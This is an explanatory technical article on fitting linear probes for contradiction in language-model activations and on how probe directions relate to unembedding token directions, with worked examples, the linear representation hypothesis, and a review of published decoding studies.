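# Linear probes for contradiction in language models, and how probe directions relate to token directions

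## Activations, token directions and what it means for an answer to contradict a question

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to test whether those activations carry a particular piece of information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, which can measure temperature at many places at once without affecting what they measure. Researchers have since used probes on language models to detect sentiment, truthfulness and conflicts between texts.

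Contradiction is difficult to probe for because it is a relation between two texts. For example, "Anna has never smoked" contradicts "When did Anna stop smoking?" only when it is given as an answer to that question. A model that detects the contradiction has to represent this relation, which may not correspond to any word in the model's vocabulary. A fitted probe defines a direction in activation space, and every output token also has a direction in that space. How these directions compare depends on how the model computes the next token from text.

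### From text to logits

Take the question and the answer about Anna as one stretch of text. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The vector that the model holds at one token position after a given layer is the residual activation. At the outset it encodes little more than the identity of its own token. Each layer then computes an update and adds it:

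h′ = h + F(h)

Here h is the activation before the layer, h′ is the activation after it, and F is the layer's computation, which also uses the activations at earlier positions. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so the residual activation at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). This activation has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. This is one reason researchers study directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates, rather than individual coordinates.

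Attention, one of the two operations inside a layer, moves information between positions. In a typical language model, it moves information only forwards through the text, so the activation at the question mark after "smoking" cannot depend on Anna's answer, which comes later. Only activations at the answer's tokens, or at tokens after them, can reflect the contradiction.

After the last layer the model normalises the activation, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary: about 50,000 rows in GPT-2 and more than 250,000 in BLOOM, according to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The dot product of a row with the normalised activation is that token's score, or logit:

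logit(v) = u_v · norm(h_final)

A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The row u_v is the direction of token v, and the further the normalised activation extends along it, the higher the token scores. Suppose the prompt goes on to ask whether the answer conflicts with the question, and requests "Yes" or "No". The model's preference between the two is then

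logit(Yes) − logit(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · norm(h_final)

so the difference between two rows serves as a direction as well. The term "token direction" covers both cases.

Token directions do not fill the space evenly. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the unembedding matrices of several models. In models with long activation vectors, the token directions were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves most of the space free for layers to pass information to later ones. A signal for contradiction could sit in that free space, though the analysis does not show that one does.

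### Two ways of reading an activation

A linear probe for two classes computes

score = w · h + b

where h is a residual activation, w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. To fit one, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as question-and-answer pairs marked "contradictory" or "consistent", runs each through the model, and records h at a chosen layer and token position. Training adjusts w and b until the score comes out positive for one class and negative for the other. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The vector w is the probe direction. Alain and Bengio wrote the general form for any number of classes, softmax(Wh + b); with two classes only the difference between the two rows of W matters, and the formula shrinks to the one above. Logistic regression is a common way of fitting w, though not the only one.

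The choice of layer and position affects what a probe can detect. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions, each with a passage that supported or contradicted the answer the model had earlier given from memory. They recorded activations at the last position of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its reply there, and fitted a separate logistic regression at each layer. The labels marked whether the passage conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. The model had not yet written an answer when they recorded the activations, so however well the probes perform, they cannot be detecting an answer that contradicts a question.

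The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs no labelled examples. It takes the activation h_ℓ at an intermediate layer ℓ and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix straight away, skipping the layers in between:

lens(v) = u_v · norm(h_ℓ)

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains these scores as what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes lenses from probing because a lens always maps an activation to the vocabulary. A probe instead assigns the activation to a class, which requires a predefined set of labels, as teaching material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, notes. The logit lens needs no labels, but it can only return tokens. At the final word of "Anna has never smoked", a probe might score the activation as clearly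 contradictory while the lens ranks a full stop highest, because a full stop usually comes next.

An uninformative lens reading is also weak evidence that the information is missing. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token under the logit lens was often the input token. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a linear map and an offset for each layer, which translate the activation into the final layer's format before the unembedding.

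*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes another correction, the Jacobian lens. Averaging over a thousand prompts, it estimates how a small change in an intermediate activation shifts the final activations at that position and later ones. This makes it sensitive to words the model might produce later, as well as the next one. Its basic version still covers only concepts that a single token can express.

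### What an answer can contradict

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels make, so defining the target matters as much as fitting the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell white pieces from black ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99% at the fourth layer. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature definition and dataset.

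In logic, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) treats this definition as too narrow for practical work and counts two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. Under the broader definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. Both sentences must also be about the same event, so a report that Pluto's moon is 25 miles across does not contradict a report that gives a different diameter for Titan.

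Both definitions apply only to sentences that can be true or false, and a question is neither. So strictly speaking, nothing contradicts "When did Anna stop smoking?" An answer can only contradict something that comes with the question or bears on it.

| What the answer contradicts | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A presupposition of the question | When did Anna stop smoking? | She has never smoked. |
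| A constraint that the question states | Name a planet smaller than the Earth. | Jupiter. |
| A passage supplied with the question | When did Anna stop smoking? (Passage: "Anna gave up smoking in 2011.") | In 2015. |
| The facts | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney. |

The presupposition row needs the most care. Belnap and Steel, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on questions, say that a question presupposes a statement if that statement must be true for the question to have any true answer. The word "stop" carries such a presupposition because someone who stopped smoking used to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives another example, in which someone asks whether it was the knave that stole the tarts and is told that there is no knave. Most theorists call such a reply a corrective answer rather than a direct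 one, but it may still be the best reply available. Duží and Číhalová, in *Questions, Answers and Presuppositions*, hold that when the presupposition is false, its negation is the adequate and complete answer.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum and found false presuppositions in roughly a quarter of them. For example, one user asked how power plants store current, and the correct response was that they do not store it.

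Contradicting a question is different from giving a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks "When did Anna stop smoking?" and Anna never smoked. The answer "She has never smoked" contradicts the question and is right, while "In 2015" accepts the question's presupposition and is defective. Philosophers disagree over how to describe the defect. Russell would have counted a statement that rests on a false presupposition of existence as false, while Strawson argued that it can lack a truth value. A dataset that labels answers "correct" and "incorrect" therefore needs further work before it can serve as a dataset of contradictions. Similarly, the answer "Canberra" is true but contradicts a passage stating that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

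An answer can be unsupported without contradicting the passage, as "In 2015" is if the passage says only that Anna lives in Leeds. Annotators for one of the datasets that de Marneffe and colleagues used sorted pairs of texts into entailed, contradictory and neither, and an unsupported answer like this one falls under "neither". It can be hard to tell "neither" from "contradictory". In one of their pairs, the first text reports that police defused some rockets while about 100 people were working in the plant, and the second reports that 100 people were injured. The first text clearly does not support the second, but to see that they conflict, a reader must also infer that defused rockets do not go off.

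Finally, "unanswerable" describes a question, not an answer. The question about smoking is unanswerable because the Leeds passage lacks the evidence to answer it. Earlier taxonomies also classified questions with false presuppositions as unanswerable. Yu and colleagues disagree because one can answer such a question by correcting the presupposition.

Contradictory texts also tend to contain characteristic words. Yu and colleagues examined 50 Reddit comments that corrected a question and found specific verbal cues in 68% of them; 70% of those cues were negations. Antonyms, negation and mismatched numbers accounted for about 56% of the 131 contradictory pairs that de Marneffe and colleagues gathered from news, Wikipedia and similar sources. A probe could separate many contradictory answers from consistent ones by responding to "not" and "never" alone, without detecting how the texts relate.

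### The judgment, the word and the label

"Contradiction" can refer to a judgment, a word or sometimes a label, and an experiment can easily measure one of these instead of another. The judgment is that two particular texts conflict. The word "contradiction", which may be several tokens long, is one a model may be about to produce even when no two texts conflict, as in a passage on the history of logic. A label token is the word a task assigns to the verdict. For example, a prompt template in *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) instructs the model to output "Yes" if a question contains false assumptions and "No" otherwise. If the instruction were to output "Yes" only when all the assumptions were true, the correct output for a question with false assumptions would be "No". "No" is also an ordinary answer to "Does Anna smoke?", where it doesn't indicate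 a conflict.

Researchers who find a direction for contradiction may be making any of three claims about the model's judgment that an answer contradicts a question. The judgment is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations of examples held out of the probe's training. The model uses the judgment if changing the activation along that direction changes what the model does next. The judgment is sayable if the model can state it when prompted, either as a label or in a sentence of its own.

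Decodability is the easiest to establish and to over-interpret. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% on the output of its random layers. The network had learned nothing about digits, so it was not using what the probes found. Belrose and colleagues also note that probes can rely on spurious features unrelated to the model's performance, and they call for causal experiments. In these experiments, researchers remove a direction from the activation (erasure), add a multiple of it (steering), or replace an activation with its value from another prompt (called activation patching in *MicroLens* (2026) and elsewhere). They then measure the effect.

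A model may use a judgment even if it cannot state it. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that models can put only a small part of their representations into words. A model can also contain information that it leaves out of its output. *What do your logits know?* cites experiments in which lens readings of intermediate layers contained facts that the model had explicit instructions not to reveal.

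## Theory: how a fitted direction relates to the rows of the unembedding matrix

A probe direction and a token direction are both lists of numbers with one entry for each coordinate of the residual activation, so researchers can compare them by their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It is hard to interpret because different fitting methods can give very different directions for the same concept, and because a direction perpendicular to the "Yes" minus "No" direction at a middle layer may still determine whether the model answers "Yes".

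### Three ways to fit a direction

Suppose a researcher has recorded activations for contradictory answers and for consistent ones. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the two classes. The simplest probe direction is the difference of means:

w_DM = μ₊ − μ₋

To classify a new activation, the researcher projects it onto this direction and checks which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on. This method uses only the two averages and ignores how the activations scatter around them.

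The covariance-corrected form takes the scatter into account:

w_C = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate around its class average, and its other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the class. If both classes are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no classifier of any kind is more accurate on average. The log of the ratio between the two class densities is then

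log p(h | +) − log p(h | −) = w_C · h + constant

because the terms that are quadratic in h are identical for the two classes and cancel.

Logistic regression estimates neither averages nor covariances. It picks the w and b that minimise

mean over examples of log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the last term penalises large weights. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, with plenty of data and a negligible penalty, w approaches the direction of w_C. With a very strong penalty and classes of equal size, it approaches the difference of means instead. The penalty thus affects where the probe points as well as how long its weight vector is.

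### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the activation has three coordinates. Its mean is (1, 0, 0) for contradictory answers and (−1, 0, 0) for consistent answers, so the class means differ by (2, 0, 0). Within each class, each coordinate has Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise in the first two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8, and the noise in the third is independent of both. The unembedding row for "Yes" minus the row for "No" is (0, 0, 1).

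The difference of means uses only axis 1. The two averages are 2 apart, so the midpoint is one standard deviation from each, and 84% of examples fall on the correct side.

For the corrected probe, Σ⁻¹(2, 0, 0) is (5.56, −4.44, 0), or (0.78, −0.62, 0) scaled to length 1. Along this direction, the gap between the averages shrinks from 2 to 1.56, but the standard deviation shrinks much more, from 1 to 0.47. The midpoint is therefore 1.67 standard deviations from each average, so the probe classifies 95% of examples correctly.

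The improvement comes from axis 2, on which the classes do not differ. When axis 2 is high, axis 1 is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to contradiction. Subtracting part of axis 2 from axis 1 removes some of that noise. The two probe directions have a cosine of 0.78 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0 with the token direction.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, with classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a classifier puts more weight on a measurement with no signal than on the one that carries it. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a simpler case. Suppose one measurement equals the target minus some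 noise, and another equals the noise alone. Their sum is exactly the target, so the best model gives both a weight of 1, although the second measurement has nothing to do with the target.

Weights describe how to extract a signal from measurements. The pattern describes how the signal shows up in them. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the conversion from one to the other that Haufe and colleagues introduced:

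a = Σ_x w

Here a is the pattern, w the weights and Σ_x the covariance of all the data, with both classes pooled. In the three-dimensional example, applying this formula to the corrected probe (0.78, −0.62, 0) gives (1.06, 0, 0), which points along the difference of means. The corrected probe's pattern always points in this direction, because pooling the two classes only adds a multiple of the mean difference to the result.

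The weights are better for detecting contradictions, while the pattern is better for describing how contradiction changes the activation. The difference matters for steering because adding the corrected probe direction to an activation also moves it along axis 2, which contradiction never does.

### Three estimators on a real conflict

Directions fitted to real models can be much further apart than those in the example. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models a system prompt (instructions from the developer) that conflicted with the user's message. For example, the system prompt might require JSON, a structured data format, while the user asked for plain English. The benchmark had 41 such conflicts, and a program checked which instruction each response followed. Every prompt in the probing experiment contained a conflict, so the probes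 predicted which instruction the model would follow, not whether the two instructions contradicted each other.

The team fitted all three probes at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81 at layer 14, the corrected probe reached 0.97 at layer 26, and logistic regression reached 0.92 at layer 20. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the difference of means and the corrected probe, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected probe and logistic regression. Two other models gave similar results.

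| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Peak accuracy, corrected | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Peak accuracy, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy from prompt metadata alone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cosine, difference of means and corrected | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Cosine, difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
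| Cosine, corrected and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

The metadata row comes from a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two prompts and which instruction was in the system prompt. The difference of means hardly improves on this classifier in any of the three models. All three estimators decode the outcome better than chance, but only the corrected probe and logistic regression clearly decode information beyond those surface features.

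The three directions are perpendicular to different boundaries, which agree on many of the examples. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them as perpendicular to the same boundary, but a flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction. A difference of means and its corrected form can have a cosine as low as 0.022 only if the noise variance along the most variable direction is at least 8,000 times the variance along the least variable one (author's arithmetic).

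Some of the disagreement may also be estimation error. The team fitted logistic regression to 5,000 examples with five-fold cross-validation, so each fit used about 4,000 examples, while an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and the regularization penalty determines which one the method returns.

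The probes also depended on the position and the task. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, a corrected probe trained at the end of the system prompt performed near chance at other positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 0.50 when tested on another, compared with 0.68 within a category. "The direction" for an outcome therefore means a direction obtained with one method, at one position, from one set of examples. The choice of direction also affects steering, and the most accurate probe was not the most effective steering vector.

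### What a zero cosine means at a middle layer

In the three-dimensional example both probe directions are perpendicular to "Yes" minus "No". If the three coordinates were the model's normalised final activation, adding any amount of either direction would leave the difference between the two logits unchanged. At a middle layer this does not follow, because later layers still have to run. Suppose one of them copies axis 1 onto axis 3:

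h₃′ = h₃ + h₁

Ignoring normalisation, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits as a function of the middle-layer activation is now h₁ + h₃. Moving the activation by 2 along the difference of means therefore raises the logit difference by 2. The effective token direction at the middle layer is (1, 0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the difference of means and 0.55 with the corrected probe. The raw token direction, (0, 0, 1), still has a cosine of 0 with both.

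If this model answered "Yes" whenever the logit difference was positive, it would be right 76% of the time, because axis 3 adds its own noise and nothing cancels the noise on axis 1. The corrected probe is right 95% of the time on the same activations.

Now suppose the later layer copies axis 2 instead. The class averages do not differ on axis 2, so the copy does not help distinguish contradictory answers from consistent ones. Adding the corrected probe direction would still push the model towards "No", because that direction has a component of −0.62 on axis 2. An intervention along a weight vector can therefore change the output even if the model does not use the concept that the probe detects.

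A model's layers are not linear, so the effective token direction changes from prompt to prompt. The Jacobian lens estimates its average across prompts. Comparing a probe direction directly with the rows of the unembedding matrix skips the later layers, as the logit lens does, so it can miss any effect that depends on them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

At the final layer, token directions, probes and steering can be related exactly. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three meanings researchers gave this hypothesis: that pairs of words differ by a common vector, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it. The paper gives conditions under which the three are connected.

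They work with the logits at the final layer, u_v · z, where z is the normalised final activation. They define a concept as something that the text influences, that influences the next word, and that can change while everything else stays the same. They consider only concepts with two values and assume that the value can always be read from the output word, as "king" implies male and "queen" implies female. Pairs of words that differ only in that value, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", then fully specify the concept.

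The hypothesis itself enters as the next premise. For every such pair, the difference between the two rows must point in the same direction g:

u_queen − u_king = α g, with α > 0

The factor α may vary from pair to pair, but it has to be positive, so that every pair points from male to female. If the premise holds, the link to probing takes one line. When the next word is either "king" or "queen", the softmax denominator cancels and the log odds of "queen" are

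(u_queen − u_king) · z = α g · z

This has the form of a linear probe with weights g, although nobody has trained one. A trained probe for gender could pick up features of French if the French texts in its training examples were mostly about men, whereas g depends only on the word pairs.

Steering needs a vector s that changes gender and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not. Writing g′ for the direction of any concept separable from gender, s has to satisfy

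s · g > 0 and s · g′ = 0

Adding c·s to the final activation then changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by cα(s · g), but does not change the log odds for a pair that differs only in the other concept. The vectors s and g need not be parallel, so the distinction between weights and patterns also applies at the output layer, with g as the weights and s, the change in the activation, as the pattern.

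### The causal inner product

To obtain s from g, one needs a rule that turns weights into displacements. The ordinary dot product supplies one, which is to use the same list of numbers for both, but training does not single it out. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace

u_v → A u_v + β and z → A⁻ᵀ z

(A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed.) Every next-token probability stays the same, but the cosines between token directions generally change. The model's predictions alone therefore do not determine whether two token directions are perpendicular.

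Park and colleagues choose an inner product (a generalised dot product) that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. To compute one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, should not help to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the options to a family with one free scale factor for each dimension. Nothing in the theory fixes these factors, so they set them all to 1, which gives

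⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ g′ and s = Cov(u)⁻¹ g

where Cov(u) is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix. The second formula looks like the corrected probe, which also multiplies a difference by an inverse covariance. But the corrected probe uses the covariance of activations and turns a displacement into weights, while this formula uses the covariance of token rows and turns weights into a displacement.

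The team tested the account on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts expressed by pairs of single-token words. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, each pair's difference aligned with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction did not. Adding the steering vector for gender after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

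*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why training would produce parallel differences, based on a simplified model of language. A text such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some binary concepts, such as royalty, and leaves others open, such as gender. The values of all the concepts together determine the next token. The paper proves that if the language model's log odds for a concept are the same whatever the other concepts are, the row differences for that concept are parallel, apart from components that the argument cannot constrain.

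A further theorem relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, rather than on matching log odds. Part of next-token prediction is separating texts in which a concept is on from texts in which it is off. With the text representations held fixed, gradient descent on this problem drives all the row differences for the concept towards a single direction, the one that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The theorem covers only a simplified piece of training. Jiang and colleagues also assume, like Park and colleagues, that the next token determines the value of every concept.

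### Why contradiction falls outside the premises

No word pair differs in contradiction the way "king" and "queen" differ in gender. "Never" contradicts a presupposition in reply to "When did Anna stop smoking?", but it is an ordinary answer to "How often does Anna smoke?" Whether a reply is a contradiction depends on how it relates to the question, so it can't be determined from the output token alone.

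A prompt can pair "Yes" with contradiction and "No" with its absence, but swapping the labels reverses the sign of the difference between the two words' unembedding rows. No single g with positive α fits both prompts, so contradiction has no token direction in Park and colleagues' sense. If we kept only prompts in which "Yes" marks a contradiction, the word pair would define the concept "the model is about to output Yes", which also applies to prompts unrelated to contradiction, such as a question about the weather.

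Nguyen and Leng (2025) raise the same objection for truthfulness in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false. They add that even when a concept has a word pair, the pair does not identify that concept alone. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a pack of cards.

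Their alternative is to define a concept as a unit vector and estimate it from pairs of contrasting prompts. If δᵢ is the difference between the activations for the i-th pair, the estimate points along

∑ᵢ δᵢ / ‖Ψδᵢ‖

where Ψ is a matrix that sets how to measure length. With Ψ equal to the identity, this is the difference of means with every pair scaled to the same length first. Contradiction fits this definition easily, since a researcher can pair a contradictory answer with a consistent one. The price is that the direction no longer comes from the unembedding matrix, so the definition predicts nothing about its angle with any token.

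*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park and others, extends the original account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. The extended account doesn't need a contrasting word, but it still describes a property of the output, whereas contradiction is a relation between two texts.

The theorems neither imply nor rule out a linear direction for contradiction in language models. Only measurements on particular models can show whether one exists.

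### What the 2026 critiques add

Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Park and of Jiang are also restricted to the activation that the unembedding matrix multiplies. A researcher who fits a contradiction probe at layer 15 of a 32-layer model therefore cannot cite the theorems to support it. In experiments, however, the most accurate probes and the most effective steering usually occur at intermediate layers, and several of the known non-linear representations appear at the last layer. Why this happens is an open problem.

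Park's account also leaves out ordinary supervised probes. The token rows fix the weights in that account, whereas a supervised probe learns its weights and threshold from labelled examples. Lee and colleagues treat the two as the same only when the learned weights align with the token difference.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines the meaning of the cosine. A difference of means is a displacement from one activation to another, while a probe's weight vector maps an activation to a number. The two respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Ah, a displacement d becomes Ad, but the weights w must become A⁻ᵀw for the probe to give the same scores.

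Suppose we record axis 1 of the three-dimensional example in units ten times smaller, so that all its values grow by a factor of 10. The difference of means becomes (20, 0, 0). The corrected probe's weight on axis 1 shrinks by a factor of 10, and its direction, scaled back to length 1, becomes (0.12, −0.99, 0). Its predictions stay the same, but its cosine with the difference of means falls from 0.78 to 0.12.

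Like a probe's weight vector, a row u of the unembedding matrix maps an activation to a number, in this case a logit. Applying u to the difference between the class means gives u · (μ₊ − μ₋), which at the final layer is the difference in average logit between the classes. This quantity stays the same under any change of coordinates, but the cosine between a probe's weights and u can change, even though both are weight vectors.

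Two weight vectors can have a cosine of zero and still give correlated scores. In the example, the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each class.

Yao and colleagues still regard a cosine between a probe and a steering vector as meaningful if the researcher states which geometry it assumes. Ordinary Euclidean geometry has some justification at the residual activation, because each layer's normalisation depends on Euclidean length, and because rotations, which leave the model's behaviour unchanged, also leave cosines unchanged. Using probe weights as a steering vector requires more than a stated geometry, because the size of the displacement matters as well as its direction.

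Another criticism concerns the evidence for the causal inner product. In Park and colleagues' experiment, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts for separable concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports such perpendicularity practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Lee and colleagues likewise note that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The exceptions in Park and colleagues' experiment are more informative, because related concepts, such as the various verb forms, had clearly non-zero inner products with one another, which chance would not produce.

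### Not a row, nearly orthogonal, invisible

Reports that a probe direction is "not a token direction" can mean very different things.

The weakest claim is that the fitted direction is not a row of the unembedding matrix. This is almost always true and mostly uninformative, because a fitted direction has essentially no chance of exactly matching a row, even when a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives the matrix 150,000 rows.

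A stronger claim is that the direction is nearly orthogonal to particular rows, such as those for "Yes", "No" and "contradiction". This claim covers only those rows. If the vocabulary of the three-dimensional example also contained "never", with the row (1, 0, 0), the difference of means would be perpendicular to the "Yes" row minus the "No" row but parallel to the "never" row. Adding this difference to the final activation would raise the logit of "never" by 2.

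The strongest claim is that the direction is invisible to the whole matrix, meaning that moving the final activation along it changes no next-token probability. Leaving normalisation aside, this happens only if the movement adds the same amount to every logit, since the softmax ignores a constant shift. For a direction v, the condition is

vᵀ Cov(u) v = 0

because the left side is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the change in the logits. A model with 4,096 coordinates and 150,000 tokens has far more rows than dimensions. If the differences between rows span all 4,096 dimensions, no direction satisfies the condition. Every probe direction is then an exact weighted sum of rows, and moving along it at the final layer changes the probability of at least some tokens. Park and colleagues' formula presupposes this, because Cov(u) has an inverse only if no direction is invisible.

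A direction can still have only a weak effect on the logits if it lies mostly outside the dimensions where the unembedding rows concentrate. Elhage and colleagues found that the rows of some models concentrate in a small fraction of the dimensions. To measure how much this applies to a contradiction probe v, a researcher can compare vᵀ Cov(u) v for the probe with its value for random directions of the same length.

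### How small a cosine chance produces

A small cosine between two directions is normal in a high-dimensional space. The figures below are this report's own calculations, not measurements. They assume isotropy, meaning that each row is equally likely to point in any direction, regardless of the probe.

Under this assumption, the cosine between a probe direction and a single row averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates that is 1/64, or 0.0156. The average absolute cosine is

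√(2/π) / 64 ≈ 0.012

The largest of many cosines is bigger than a typical one. Among 150,000 random rows, about one should have a cosine more than 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so the largest absolute cosine should be around 4.5/64, or 0.07.

How the researcher chose the token determines which of the two numbers to use. If a probe has a cosine of 0.05 with the "Yes" row minus the "No" row, and the researcher chose that pair in advance, the cosine is 3.2 standard deviations from zero and would rarely occur by chance. If 0.05 is instead the highest absolute cosine from a search of the whole vocabulary, it is lower than the maximum that random rows would produce. Searching all differences between two rows raises that maximum to about 0.1.

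Actual rows are not isotropic. If both the rows and the probe direction occupied only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the average absolute cosine would rise to 0.04 and the largest to about 0.22. If the probe lay mostly outside the rows' dimensions, both values would fall below the isotropic ones. Rows may also share a common component. Adding the same vector to every row changes no probability (the β in the transformation above), but it changes every row's cosine with the probe. Subtracting the average row, or comparing only differences between rows, removes this effect. Comparing the model's real rows with random directions, or with probes fitted to shuffled labels, gives a better baseline than assuming isotropic rows.

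In the instruction-hierarchy results on Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means and the corrected probe had an average absolute cosine of 0.022, less than twice what two random directions would have, even though both came from the same activations and labels. So a similarly low cosine between a contradiction probe and a label token would not, on its own, show that the two carry different information.

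## Decoding studies of contradiction, support and correctness

Comparing a contradiction probe with the rows of the unembedding matrix is worthwhile only if the probe detects contradictions. Researchers have fitted probes to several related judgments, such as whether a story's ending contradicts its opening, whether a sentence is true given a premise, whether a passage conflicts with what a model has memorised, and whether an answer is correct. Several of these probes are at least 90% accurate, but the best results are for judgments other than contradiction.

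### An observer model for finished text

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, come closest to labelling contradiction itself. They ran a source text followed by a continuation through an "observer", a frozen language model that did not write the text. A logistic regression then classified the observer's residual activation at the full stop ending the continuation. They chose the layer by validation within the training data and scored the probe by five-fold cross-validation.

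Two of the datasets contain news articles with summaries, 1,000 examples each from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. A GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence of each summary with a new one that either kept to the article or added an invented detail. The third dataset, ContraTales, contains 2,000 short stories that the team created for the purpose. Each story's opening sentence states a fact, such as that Jack has been bald for ten years. The final sentence either is consistent with that fact or contradicts it, for instance by sending Jack for a haircut.

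The probe reached an F1 score of 0.97 on XSum, 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.75 on ContraTales. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged endings that really are bad, with recall, the share of bad endings that the probe flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Only ContraTales has labels for contradiction. The labels in the news sets mark a lack of support, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to supply a detail that a reader could not infer from the article.

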